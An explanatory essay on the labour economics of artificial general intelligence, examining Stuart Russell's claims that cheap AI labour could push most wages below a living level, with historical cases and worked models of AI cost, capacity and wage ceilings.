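# Would AGI drive wages toward zero? Stuart Russell's argument and the economics of cheap AI labour

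## What sets a person's pay, and what could AGI change?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do any task that people can do. Economists disagree about how it would affect wages. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that once machines can do nearly all human work more cheaply, most people's labour will no longer earn them a living. Many economists reply that people would still have work worth paying for. A few ideas about what determines pay, most of them much older than AI, make the disagreement easier to follow.

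The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, but they mention only cognitive tasks when they report what AI researchers and industry leaders expect soon. That narrower meaning leaves out physical work such as bricklaying. Here AGI includes physical work, which AI would do through robots. "AI labour" is the work that such systems do and that a person could otherwise do.

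### Why the last hour sets the wage

Suppose a bakery has one oven. One baker makes 20 loaves an hour. A second adds 14, since the two share the oven, and a third adds only 8. Each loaf brings in $3 after flour and fuel, so the third baker's hour is worth $24 to the owner. If bakers cost $22 an hour, the owner hires the third but not a fourth, who would add only 4 loaves, worth $12.

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal product. OpenStax's *The Theory of Labor Markets* gives the textbook rule that a profit-seeking firm never pays a worker more than the value of that marginal product, and keeps hiring until the last worker's output is worth just the going wage. Competition keeps pay from falling far below that value. If the owner offered the third baker $15, the bakery across the road could offer $16 and still gain. The first baker earns the same as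 the third because the three are interchangeable, and the bakery loses 8 loaves whichever one quits. The money the owner keeps from the earlier loaves pays for the oven and the rent, and leaves some profit.

In practice, an employer with few rivals can pay less than the marginal product, and a union can win back some of the difference. But an employer loses money if it pays more for the last hour of work than that hour brings in, so the marginal product still limits the wage anyone can bargain for.

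Better equipment often raises that limit. A ditch digger shifts more earth with a backhoe than with a shovel, to borrow an OpenStax example. It can also lower it. Suppose the baker installs an automated line that needs one person to mind it, and suppose the price of bread stays put:

| | Loaves added per hour, old oven | Value | Loaves added per hour, automated line | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
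| First baker | 20 | $60 | 60 | $180 |
| Second baker | 14 | $42 | 6 | $18 |
| Third baker | 8 | $24 | 1 | $3 |

With all three at work, output per baker rises from 14 loaves to about 22. The third baker's contribution drops from $24 to $3. At a wage of $22 the owner keeps one baker and lets two go. If every employer in town does the same and the displaced bakers have nowhere else to turn, pay has to sink to $3 before all three have work again. (In a real town bread would get cheaper and people would buy more of it, which pulls the other way.)

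Productivity, measured as output per worker, can rise while the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker, falls and takes wages down with it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) make this point in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that whatever raises total productivity ends up raising pay. Economists generally presume that average and marginal product move together. They always do in the Cobb-Douglas production function, a popular equation for the whole economy, because its form keeps the two in fixed proportion. Nothing guarantees this in general, and automation widens the gap between them.

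### Substitutes, complements and what a machine's time costs

An input is a substitute for labour if it replaces workers, and a complement if it makes their labour more valuable. The automated line is a substitute for the second and third bakers and a complement to whoever minds it. Mechanical switching was mostly a substitute for telephone operators. AT&T introduced it in one American city after another between 1920 and 1940. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that operator employment fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade of a city's change.

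The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, from zero (not at all) to infinity (perfectly). If machine time gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use 0.5 per cent more of it per hour of labour when the elasticity is 0.5, and 2 per cent more when it is 2. When the elasticity is below one, cheaper machines raise workers' share of income, because firms add too little machine time to offset its lower price. When it is above one, the machine owners' share rises.

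According to Autor and colleagues, the consensus among macroeconomists is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is below one. This offers limited reassurance because the figure describes all work together, and a machine may still replace a person perfectly in a single task, such as connecting a call. In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks complement one another, as kneading and baking do, but an hour of machine time and an hour of labour are interchangeable in any task that machines can do. Wages then depend heavily on how many tasks machines become able to do.

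For such a task, an employer has no reason to pay a person $20 for an hour of work that AI does equally well for $2. That $2 is the replacement cost, the cost of having AI do an hour of a person's work.

A replacement cost has to include the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use given up. If the bakery's oven could produce $70 of cakes in an hour, then baking bread in that hour costs the owner $70 of cakes, whatever the gas bill. Compute, the computing capacity on which AI runs, also has an opportunity cost. It is finite at any moment, so a chip used to answer the bakery's phone can't be used to design a drug at the same time. Several of the economists' replies to Russell rest on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if one is worse at it.

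### Four outcomes that can move apart

People who worry that AI will "take the jobs" may have any of four things in mind. The money wage is the figure on the payslip. The real wage is what that money buys. If money wages fall by 10 per cent while prices halve, real wages rise by 80 per cent. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Employment is the number of people with jobs.

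Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 per cent. AI then raises output to 300, while the labour share falls to 30 per cent. Workers' total real pay rises by half, from 60 to 90, even though their share of output has halved. At the new level of output, total pay would fall below the original 60 only if the labour share dropped below 20 per cent.

However, average pay can rise while many people earn less. If all 100 people keep their jobs and share equally, each goes from 0.6 to 0.9. If ten sought-after specialists take 45 of the 90, the other ninety people get 0.5 each, which is less than they started with. If only 50 people still have jobs, they average 1.8, three times the old pay, while the other 50 earn nothing.

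The labour share equals the real wage divided by output per worker, an identity the economic historian Crafts uses in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). The wage here must be adjusted for the prices of what workers produce, which may not move with the prices of what they buy. The labour share falls whenever this wage grows more slowly than output per worker, even if pay is growing at a good rate. In the United States, the share fell by about 6 percentage points between the early 2000s and 2020, according to figures in Autor and colleagues.

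Pay can also fall long before jobs disappear, as it did for Britain's handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home until the power loom undercut them. In 1806 they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 25 per cent less, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Yet their numbers did not start to fall until the 1830s. The factories were not hiring fast enough to absorb them, many weavers hated factory conditions, and Lancashire had no other booming trade. So they kept weaving for less and less pay.

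The opposite can also happen. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the stylised example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, three jobs disappear, and the attendant's wage may not change.

### Why pay rose through two centuries of automation

In pre-industrial economies, pay usually stayed near the subsistence wage, which just covers what a person needs to live. It rose after the Black Death, when workers were scarce, and in most places fell back as the population recovered. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, Clark (2005) found no trend in the real wages of English building workers before 1800.

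Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, dates Britain's escape from this pattern to the seventeenth century, earlier than Clark's series suggests. He divides the history of Britain and America since 1620 into phases, and output per worker grew in all of them. Average real wages grew from 1620 to 1770, were flat during the Industrial Revolution, and grew again from about 1840 to the 1970s. Average pay in the United States has risen only negligibly since 1973. Factories were displacing cottage work during the first flat period, and services were displacing manufacturing during the second.

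Economic historians disagree about how bad the first pause was. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts finds that by 1820 output per worker had risen by about 16 per cent since 1770 and real wages by about 12 per cent, with labour's share little changed over the whole period. If that is right, the average worker waited for higher pay mainly because there was so little growth to share. That explanation doesn't cover the weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

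Over the long run, however, machines took over many tasks and average pay rose many times over. Part of the reason is that machines made goods cheaper. A square yard of lace cost 100 shillings early in the nineteenth century, but by the 1850s steam-powered machines had cut the price to sixpence, a two-hundredth of what it had been. The women who made lace by hand lost their living, while everybody who bought lace had money left over for other things, which somebody had to make. Sometimes demand rose for workers in a related trade. By 1795, machines had cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours to about 300, and the plentiful, cheap yarn gave handloom weavers their best years before the power loom arrived.

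Acemoglu and Johnson judge that new tasks did more, because such tasks raise the marginal product of labour directly. Tawil reports that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Autor and colleagues find that such work pays better than older work in the same line. They say this is because few people have the expertise at first, and that the premium shrinks as others learn. But Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks did not become widespread in Britain until after about 1850.

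Workers also got more capital to work with. According to Allen, between 1879 and 1914 the average American blast-furnace establishment grew from 122 workers to 183, while its horsepower rose about tenfold and its yearly output rose from 5,552 tons to 81,363, or nearly ten times as much iron per worker. Some of the new equipment replaced people, such as the hoists that took over from labourers who had tipped ore into the furnace by wheelbarrow. But each larger furnace still needed a crew, and real wages rose over the period.

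Acemoglu and Johnson think politics is also critical to explaining why workers did not share in the early gains from industrialisation. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

### A machine that can also do the new tasks

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about how machinery affects workers within four years. In 1817 he assured a correspondent that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". In 1821, while Parliament was considering the weavers' distress, he added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* and wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor". The two remarks are compatible, because the second drops the first's assumption that machines always leave some need for human labour. AGI would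 make that assumption false.

Each of the forces that raised pay depended on people doing some job that machines could not yet do. Cheap yarn helped weavers because weaving still had to be done by hand. New occupations went to people because no machine could do them. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations need not go to people, because a new job is a new combination of old abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, which involves defining a goal, writing a draft, reading and judging the result, and deciding whether to try again. People did all of those things long before there were chatbots. A machine that already had the basic abilities could do the new job as soon as the job appeared. No such machine existed during two centuries of automation, so that history is weak evidence for either optimism or pessimism about what one would do to pay.

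Autor and colleagues think new work has kept the labour share up. Without it, they write, machines could take over more and more tasks until the labour share approaches zero and the wage falls to the cost of renting a machine for the same work, which may be less than a subsistence wage. They also quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared the future of human workers to that of farm horses after the tractor.

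None of this makes a wage collapse certain. The argument about new jobs assumes that human work consists of a fixed set of basic tasks. Korinek and Suh also examine a case in which tasks get harder without limit, enough of them always remain for people, and wages may rise forever. AI may also be able to do a task but be too expensive or scarce to do it everywhere. People might still be needed for a bottleneck task, one that must expand for the economy to keep growing. There is also human-supplied work, which buyers value partly because a person does it.

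### Wages are only one kind of income

People also live on dividends, interest and rent, and on transfers such as pensions and benefits. In the economy above, with an output of 300 and a labour share of 30 per cent, the other 210 goes to owners. If all 100 people owned equal stakes, each would receive 2.1 on top of 0.9 in pay. Even someone who lost their job would be far better off than before. If ten people owned everything, each of the ten would receive 21, and the rest would have only their wages and whatever taxes on the 210 paid for.

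Income can also shift from one kind of property owner to another while workers' share stays the same. Crafts estimates that profits rose from about 17 per cent of British national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, while the share that fell was mainly landowners'. Most people of working age today own far too little to live on, so if wages collapsed, their incomes would too unless ownership or transfers also changed.

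## What does Stuart Russell claim, and how does he argue for it?

Russell gives his fullest account of AI and work in chapter 4 of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers that is mostly about how to keep control of advanced AI. He says he is "by no means qualified to opine" on what is really a matter for economists, but he discusses it because he thinks it is too important to leave to them. He has since returned to the issue in interviews, usually for a few sentences at a time, and his wording has become starker.

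Russell starts with Aristotle's remark that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would need no workmen. He writes that everyone agrees employment falls at first when an employer mechanises a job, but they disagree about what he calls compensation effects, the later changes that create work elsewhere. Optimists point to the jobs that appeared after earlier industrial revolutions, while pessimists reply that machines will do the new jobs too. People whose physical labour lost its value could sell mental labour instead, and Russell asks what they will have left to sell once machines do that as well.

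### The paintbrush curve

Russell uses house painting to show why both camps have a point, with the width of the brush representing the degree of automation. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years and nobody hires a painter. With a one-millimetre brush, a handful of painters decorate the royal palace, and with a one-centimetre brush, the nobility hire painters too. At ten centimetres, most homeowners can afford a painter, and thousands of painters have jobs. Rollers and spray guns, which Russell counts as a brush about a metre wide, lower the price further, but by then demand may be close to satisfied, and the number of painters drops somewhat. Finally, one person manages a hundred painting robots, a house takes an hour, and very few painters are left.

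The hump comes from arithmetic. The number of painters equals the number of houses painted divided by the number each painter paints. Suppose better tools double each painter's output and halve the price. Employment then rises by half if customers order three times as much painting, but falls by a quarter if they order only one and a half times as much.

Whether employment rises or falls depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If output per painter grows at a yearly rate g and prices fall as fast as productivity rises, employment grows by about (ε − 1)g a year. With g at 4 per cent, the number of painters grows by 2 per cent a year if the elasticity is 1.5 and shrinks by 2 per cent a year if it is 0.5.

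Russell labels his graph "notional" and offers no data on house painters. He credits the mathematics to the economist James Bessen, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) reports the same hump in American cotton textiles, steel and cars. In each industry, employment grew for decades while output per worker rose fast, then fell as output per worker kept rising. Over the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth, yet employment in the industry grew. Many people at the start of that century owned a single set of clothes, so they bought far more cloth once it was cheap. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had full wardrobes and the price elasticity of demand had fallen from above one to below one, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

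So the painter curve does describe three real and important industries. But all three are in manufacturing, and imports took some of the American jobs during the decline. The rise can also last a long time, more than a century in textiles. Russell's curve has no dates, so we can't tell from its shape whether software or nursing is about to gain or lose jobs. He puts graffiti removal, environmental clean-up and house-building in poorer countries on the rising side, but he expects most industries to end up far down the other side in the long run.

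The curve also doesn't show pay. The last painter, with a hundred robots, might earn a good deal more than the painters with rollers ever did.

Optimists often cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. Russell answers that the number of American tellers roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, but the population grew by 50 per cent and the financial sector by more than 400 per cent, so cash machines may not have caused any of the growth. Between 2010 and 2016 about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs, which he takes as a sign that the occupation has passed its peak. That is plausible, but technology may not have caused the fall either, since those years followed a banking crisis.

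### Does a fall in each industry mean a fall overall?

As evidence that whole industries are already past the peak, Russell quotes a *New York Times* article by Eduardo Porter. Porter cited the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons and wrote that over forty years jobs had fallen in every industry that introduced technology that raised productivity. The number of people on American payrolls still rose from about 90 million in 1979 to about 150 million in 2019, so the losses in those industries did not mean that the economy as a whole was losing jobs.

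Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, followed industries across rich countries for four decades, using productivity growth as a sign of automation. Employment tended to fall in the industries where productivity grew, though this was an average relationship, so "every single industry" is too strong. But they also found that gains elsewhere reversed these losses, because industries that bought the cheaper output expanded and higher incomes raised spending in general. Russell reports the losses but omits the gains, which matter more to the question of jobs.

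Their other main finding, that labour's share of income also fell in the automating industries, would have supported Russell's argument, because in this case other industries did not make up the loss. Russell makes a similar point on the next page, writing that automation generally moves income from workers to the owners of capital. He relies on Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's account of the "Great Decoupling", in which American wages and productivity rose together from 1947 to 1973, then wages stagnated while productivity roughly doubled. The wage line in his chart covers only workers in goods-producing industries, so it is a weaker guide to other workers' wages.

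Every industry can rise and fall without total employment ever falling. Suppose each industry employs one million people in its first generation, two million in its second and half a million in each generation after that. If one new industry appears every generation, total employment keeps growing even though each industry eventually shrinks. The total can fall only if new industries stop appearing or employ hardly any people.

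Russell considers three ways in which automated painting could create work. The first is building the robots. He argues that this must take far fewer people than the robots replace, since otherwise robot painting would cost more than ordinary painting. This argument holds for a single house if robot builders and painters earn similar wages, but it doesn't limit the total number of builders, because people may order much more painting. That extra demand is the second way. The third is that households spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs in other industries. Russell doesn't rebut this one separately. He says that economists' attempts to measure such effects have been generally inconclusive.

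Russell's case against the third effect therefore has to be the pessimists' reply that machines will do the other jobs too. The economist Daniel Susskind, who has worked with Russell on AI and the future of work, addresses the same problem in his lecture *A World Without Work*. He tries to explain how an economy could run short of work for people even though earlier fears of this kind proved wrong.

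### From fewer jobs to pay below the poverty line

After the painters and tellers, Russell turns to jobs that AI threatens more directly, including those of insurance underwriters, routine programmers and America's 3.5 million truck drivers. He argues that almost any work a firm can outsource is a good candidate for automation, because outsourcing already means splitting a job into tasks that an outsider can do without knowing the context.

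Russell's main prediction is that it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people within the next few decades. This would push wages below the poverty line for those who cannot compete for the highly skilled jobs that remain. He quotes Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who wrote that some categories of labour may become unable to earn a subsistence income, and adds that this happened to horses.

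Russell's prediction covers only routine work. Some skilled jobs would remain, and the prediction doesn't imply that their pay would fall. But Russell thinks few people would get one of them. He writes that the world might need five or ten million data scientists and robot engineers, while a billion or so jobs are at risk, though he doesn't explain where the billion comes from. On those figures, retraining for these jobs would help at most one in a hundred of the people affected. AGI as defined here would do the skilled jobs as well.

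### A twin who works for nothing

Russell put the argument in a more extreme form in a 2022 interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*. He imagined that technology gave everybody alive a twin who was "more cheerful and less hungover" and would work unpaid. He then asked how many people would keep their jobs and answered, "I think the answer is zero."

Russell went on to say that economists had long believed they had a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible, so something must be wrong with the theorem. He didn't say which theorem he meant. He added that opinion in the profession had shifted, and recalled a dinner at Davos in 2015 where one distinguished economist after another called AI and technological unemployment the biggest economic problem in the world.

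Susskind (2025) describes a different shift, in which economists began to study tasks instead of whole jobs. An older theory of technology and skills implied that real wages would rise for all workers, though faster for some than for others. Economists rethought it after real wages fell for large groups of people, most of whom still had work.

The difference between jobs and pay also matters for the twins. In the simplest textbook market, the wage falls until everyone who wants to work at that wage has a job. Lasting unemployment is impossible in such a market only because pay can fall without limit. The twins don't refute this, because a person could keep their job by working for free, as the twin does. So under Russell's assumptions, "no jobs" and "no pay" are much the same, and a theorem that rules out lasting unemployment doesn't show that wages will stay above zero.

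The thought experiment has a gap, though, because Russell gives each of us only one twin. As long as twins are scarce, employers will bid for them as they do for bakers, and the twins' owners can charge well above nothing, however little the twins would accept. One twin each doubles the workforce. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where workers receive 60 per cent of output, doubling the workforce while buildings and equipment stay the same multiplies the wage by 2 to the power −0.4, or about 0.76. This fall of about 24 per cent would hurt badly, but it would leave wages well above zero, and new investment would later undo some of it.

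Wages would fall to zero only if there were so many twins that employers had nothing useful for another one to do. Software that anyone can copy comes closer to this than a literal twin does. Elsewhere in *Human Compatible*, when discussing autonomous weapons, Russell calls a process scalable if doing more of it, even a million times more, takes little more than buying more hardware. AI labour may well be scalable in this sense, but the hardware still costs money and takes time to build.

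Russell expects machine labour to be abundant. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he imagines that everyone could have an organisation of software agents and robots able to build bridges or cook dinner for a hundred guests. He estimates that bringing the world up to a comfortable American standard of living would mean raising yearly output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. He thinks general-purpose AI could achieve this by using existing technology better and on a greater scale, without further revolutionary inventions.

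He adds that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. Higher land prices would hurt anyone who pays rent out of a falling wage. But if he means the kind of attention a tutor or nurse gives, a higher price for it would mean higher wages, at least relative to the prices of what machines produce. Russell doesn't develop this point, but it fits poorly with a future in which nobody's work is worth anything.

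### The 80 per cent remark

The 80% unemployment figure that newspapers picked up comes from The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a two-hour podcast interview released that December. Russell said that governments used to say they would retrain everyone as data scientists, which was ridiculous because the world doesn't need four billion of them. Now, he said, governments are suddenly staring "80% unemployment in the face".

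He gave no date or calculation for this. A little later he used the same number when asking what would happen to government finances if 80 per cent of the population moved from regular employment into self-employment, as most therapists have, which is not unemployment. It seems best to read "80 per cent" as "most people" rather than as a forecast. The Free Press Journal's *Massive Job Cut Claim* reported it as a claim that AI could eventually automate up to around 80 per cent of existing jobs. That also differs from unemployment, since people who lose a job to a machine sometimes find another.

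Elsewhere in the interview, Russell says he expects the jobs for which employers "hire people by the hundred" to disappear, because the workers are interchangeable and employers are in effect using them as robots. He thinks there may be pockets where people remain good at something. He expects AGI to take longer than the five years or so that many heads of AI companies predict, because he thinks nobody understands how to build it properly. He thinks we already have far more computing power than we need, perhaps a thousand times more. If he is right, a shortage of chips won't delay the first AGI. But staffing the world's offices and building sites with copies of it would take much more computing power than running one.

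He also came close to a claim about pay when he said that if a few companies' robots produce everything, people who produce nothing will have no money unless there is some way of redistributing it. But he was talking about people without work, and did not discuss what those still in work would earn. In January 2026 he was still talking about jobs rather than pay. He argued that productivity gains lead to job losses once a market is saturated, this time using the car industry of the 1920s as his example.

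Russell's only direct prediction about wages, made in 2019, is that they will fall below the poverty line for people who can't get the remaining skilled jobs. He does not say in the book, the essay or the two interviews that wages will go to zero. The "zero" of 2022 was a number of jobs in a thought experiment. People who say he forecast zero wages are inferring it from his example of the twins, and that inference is fair only if AI labour is free and unlimited.

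### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, with the unstated parts filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Machines become able to do nearly all the work that people do. In 2019 Russell limits this to routine work, while by 2025 he has in mind pretty much everything we now call work. The more tasks machines can do, the fewer remain in which people complement them.
2. Machines do this work for less than a person needs to live on. This is the assumption about price, and it is stronger than Russell's "more cheaply". If AI does a $20 job for $15, the worker can still ask for $14. For pay to fall below a poverty line of, say, $8 an hour, AI has to cost less than $8.
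3. There is enough AI labour to do the work everywhere. Russell takes this assumption about quantity for granted. If there were only enough for a tenth of employers, the others would go on hiring people.
4. People eventually have enough of most things, so cheaper production stops creating jobs in the industry that makes them.
5. When people spend their savings on something else, machines do that work too. This is an assumption about complementarity, because it means that growth elsewhere no longer creates tasks that need a person.
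6. The work still left to people is too scarce, or too demanding, to support most of them.

It follows that most people can't earn a living from their labour and must get an income some other way.

Russell makes two different arguments. In the painting example, painters lose their jobs because customers have had enough painting. The twins example doesn't depend on a limit to demand: if a free machine can do any job, higher demand just leads to more machines. But satisfied demand in one industry does little harm to workers as a group while spending can move to industries that still need them. Russell's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that machines will do the new work too. He has the least evidence for this claim, which he supports with a rhetorical question and a thought experiment, though he could hardly have found much better evidence because such a machine has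 no precedent.

### The exception for interpersonal work, and what Russell would do

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a future in which machines produce most goods and services, but he doesn't expect everyone to be idle. Most people in this future supply interpersonal services that only people can provide or that we would rather get from people. His examples are psychotherapists, tutors, companions, executive coaches and carers for children and the elderly. He thinks people have an edge in such work because nearly everyone knows what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or to feel unrequited love.

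In 2022 he called this an "extra comparative advantage over machines". He seems to mean that people are better at the work, which comparative advantage in the economists' sense does not require. This advantage also explains how he could say "zero" and then recommend the interpersonal professions a minute later. A true twin would also know about unrequited love, so the thought experiment rules out the advantage by design, but real machines may lack that knowledge.

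Interpersonal work can still pay badly, as childcare does. Russell contrasts it with orthopaedic surgery, which pays very well, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge. Centuries of research have made surgery effective, but we have little idea how to improve one another's lives predictably. He wants research and education to turn towards the mind, so that professionals in subjects such as curiosity and resilience can have methods as sound as a bridge designer's.

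Russell's exception is a better reason to expect jobs than good pay. Better methods might well make an hour of care or coaching more valuable, but surgeons also earn a lot because there are few of them. If hundreds of millions of displaced workers retrained as coaches, the last hour of coaching would be worth much less than the first, and the value of the last hour sets the wage.

Russell has become more critical of universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether or not they work. In 2019 he described how taxes on consumption or on income from capital could fund it, and noted that some people see it as paradise and others as an admission of failure. On The Diary Of A CEO he called it an admission of failure himself, because it would mean we had found no economic role for people. He agrees that people would have no money without some kind of redistribution.

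Russell mainly asks for a description of the future to aim for. The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), to which Berkeley contributed, drew on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people about what kind of AI economy would be worth having. Russell said in 2025 that he had put a similar question to hundreds of researchers, economists and science-fiction writers, and that none of them could describe a world they would want their children to live in if AI did all human work. He thinks planning has to start early because institutions move slowly, and he often gives the example that Oxford took 125 years to approve a geography degree.

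Most of these proposals would help people cope with the loss of ordinary work, but one aims to prevent it. Russell wants companies to develop AI as tools for people to use, instead of the imitation humans he thinks they are building now. If that worked, AI would complement more labour and replace less of it, and several steps of his argument would fail. But a tool can also eliminate jobs, as the very wide brush does in Russell's example of the house painters.

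## How cheap and how plentiful must AI labour be to undercut people?

Russell's twin, in the World Economic Forum interview, is "willing to work for nothing", but what employers pay also depends on how many twins they can get. In the Cobb-Douglas economy described earlier, one twin per person cut the wage to about 76 per cent of its old level. With the same buildings and equipment, ten twins per person would cut it to 38 per cent, a hundred to 16 per cent, and a thousand to 6 per cent.

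AI labour, whether software or robots, costs money and is limited in supply. Its price caps what people can earn for the same work, and its quantity determines whether their pay falls to that level.

### The price ceiling

Suppose a person processes q insurance claims an hour, and AI processes the same claim equally well for c. An employer who pays a wage of w an hour pays w/q per claim. Hiring the person makes sense only if w/q is no more than c, so the highest wage anyone will pay is

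w = q × c.

With q = 10, the ceiling is $20 an hour if the price of AI processing is $2 a claim, and 20 cents an hour if it is 2 cents. To push pay below $8 an hour, the poverty line assumed earlier, the price has to be less than 80 cents a claim.

The worker doesn't receive all of w, because employing someone costs more than their wage. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), estimates what it would cost to have a person do each task, multiplying American wages by 1.3 to cover healthcare, pensions and paid leave. At that rate, a ceiling of $20 leaves about $15.40 for wages.

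People can raise their wage ceiling by using AI as a tool. Suppose a tool that costs 50 cents a claim lets someone process 30 claims an hour instead of 10. When c is $2, an employer can pay that worker up to 30 × ($2 − $0.50), or $45 an hour. If c then falls to 60 cents, the most the employer can pay is $3 an hour.

These are money wages, and if only claims processing gets cheaper, the claims worker still has the same rent to pay.

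### Costs that are easy to leave out

The c in the formula must include everything an employer spends to get a usable result. Suppose the computing for a claim costs 2 cents, but AI makes one more mistake per hundred claims than a person does, and each mistake costs $50. The extra mistakes add 50 cents a claim, which raises the ceiling from 20 cents an hour to $5.20. Liability also adds to c. One extra lawsuit per 100,000 claims, at $100,000 each, would add another dollar a claim and raise the ceiling to $15.20.

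Connecting AI to an insurer's records is mostly a one-off expense. If it costs $100,000, that adds 10 cents a claim for an insurer with a million claims and $10 a claim for one with 10,000. Small employers may therefore keep people on longer than large ones, at least until someone sells a ready-made product.

Physical work also needs a robot. A $30,000 robot that lasts three years and works 4,000 hours a year costs $2.50 an hour before power and repairs. If it works at half a person's speed, replacing an hour of human work costs $5. If it also has only 1,000 hours of work a year, that rises to $20. These inputs are all guesses for now. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) describes Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus as still in early production in November 2026.

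Checking differs from the other costs because people often do it. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals on tasks from their own occupations, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of AI work, at a cost of $86. In one of the procedures it prices, a person tries GPT-5 first, assesses the result, and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough.

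Say the task takes a person H hours, the review takes R hours, and a share p of the AI's attempts pass. Trying AI first uses R + (1 − p)H hours of human time, so it saves time only if pH is greater than R. With a 109-minute review and a pass rate of one half, that rules out any task a person can do in less than about 3 hours 40 minutes. On a six-hour task, people still put in about 4.8 hours. (This is somewhat unfair to AI, since people's work often gets reviewed too, and *GDPval* leaves out that time.)

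In such a case c doesn't cap wages, because it consists mostly of experts' wages. If their pay doubled, the cost of the AI route would nearly double too. AI puts a hard cap on pay only once employers are willing to use its work without a person checking it, or with so little checking that the checkers' pay adds almost nothing to the cost.

Even in software, where companies use agents heavily, the full cost of their work is poorly known. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and agents, notes that there is no direct scientific evidence on what it costs an agent to build a feature. It assumes that the agent reads 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and writes 40,000. It also assumes that agents' testing catches only 48 to 60 per cent of bugs, depending on the model, and that the missed bugs cost money later.

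### When AI can't serve the whole market

Suppose buyers want a million claims processed at $2 each, and AI can process only 600,000. People process the other 400,000, which takes them 40,000 hours. If they want $20 an hour, the price has to stay at $2, even though processing a claim costs the AI's owners 2 cents. The owners have no reason to charge less while they can sell all 600,000 at $2. They earn $1.98 on each claim, or about $1.19 million in total.

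As AI capacity grows, pay falls gradually towards the ceiling. The table rests on two assumptions. Buyers always spend $2 million in total, so halving the price doubles the number of claims they want processed, and people offer 40,000 hours of work whatever the pay.

| Claims AI can process | Price per claim | Pay per hour | AI owners' earnings above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $50 | none |
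| 600,000 | $2.00 | $20 | $1.19 million |
| 1.6 million | $1.00 | $10 | $1.57 million |
| 3.6 million | $0.50 | $5 | $1.73 million |
| 99.6 million | $0.02 | $0.20 | none |

AI could process a claim for 2 cents in every row after the first, yet pay ranges from $20 to 20 cents. Pay falls to the ceiling only when AI can serve everyone who wants to buy at 2 cents, which takes 166 times the capacity that brought pay down to $20. If buyers were close to having enough, so that a 1 per cent price cut raised purchases by only 0.5 per cent, 16 times that capacity would do. Satisfied demand, as in Russell's painting example, therefore makes it easier for AI to push pay down to the ceiling in a given line of work.

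Wages also depend on competition between AI owners. If one company owned all the AI, it would have no reason to expand beyond about 5.9 million claims, where its profit would peak. People would then earn about $3.16 an hour, which is very low but still 16 times the ceiling.

The least realistic assumption is that people stay in the same job. If claims processors can earn $12 an hour elsewhere, they start leaving once their pay drops to $12, and all of them have left by the time AI can handle about 1.7 million claims, so nobody ever works for 20 cents. If AI is taking over the other jobs at the same time, workers lose that option, and the relevant capacity is AI's total across the whole economy. The same chips can process claims or write software, so c also has to match what the chips could earn on other work.

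Free, unlimited AI labour would make an extra hour of anyone's work worthless. But if AI labour is cheap and limited, some useful work is left undone, so a person's hour is still worth something. How much depends on how far AI's capacity falls short of what buyers would want at a price equal to AI's cost.

### What AI and people cost on the same tasks

Where researchers have directly compared AI with human workers, AI is usually far cheaper before anyone checks its work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, savings of 96 and 90 per cent. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88 per cent less time. These costs exclude human checking, which may still be necessary, according to the study. Ten minutes of checking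 at $30 an hour would add $5, about twice the cost of the Claude agent, but the total would still be less than a third of what people charged.

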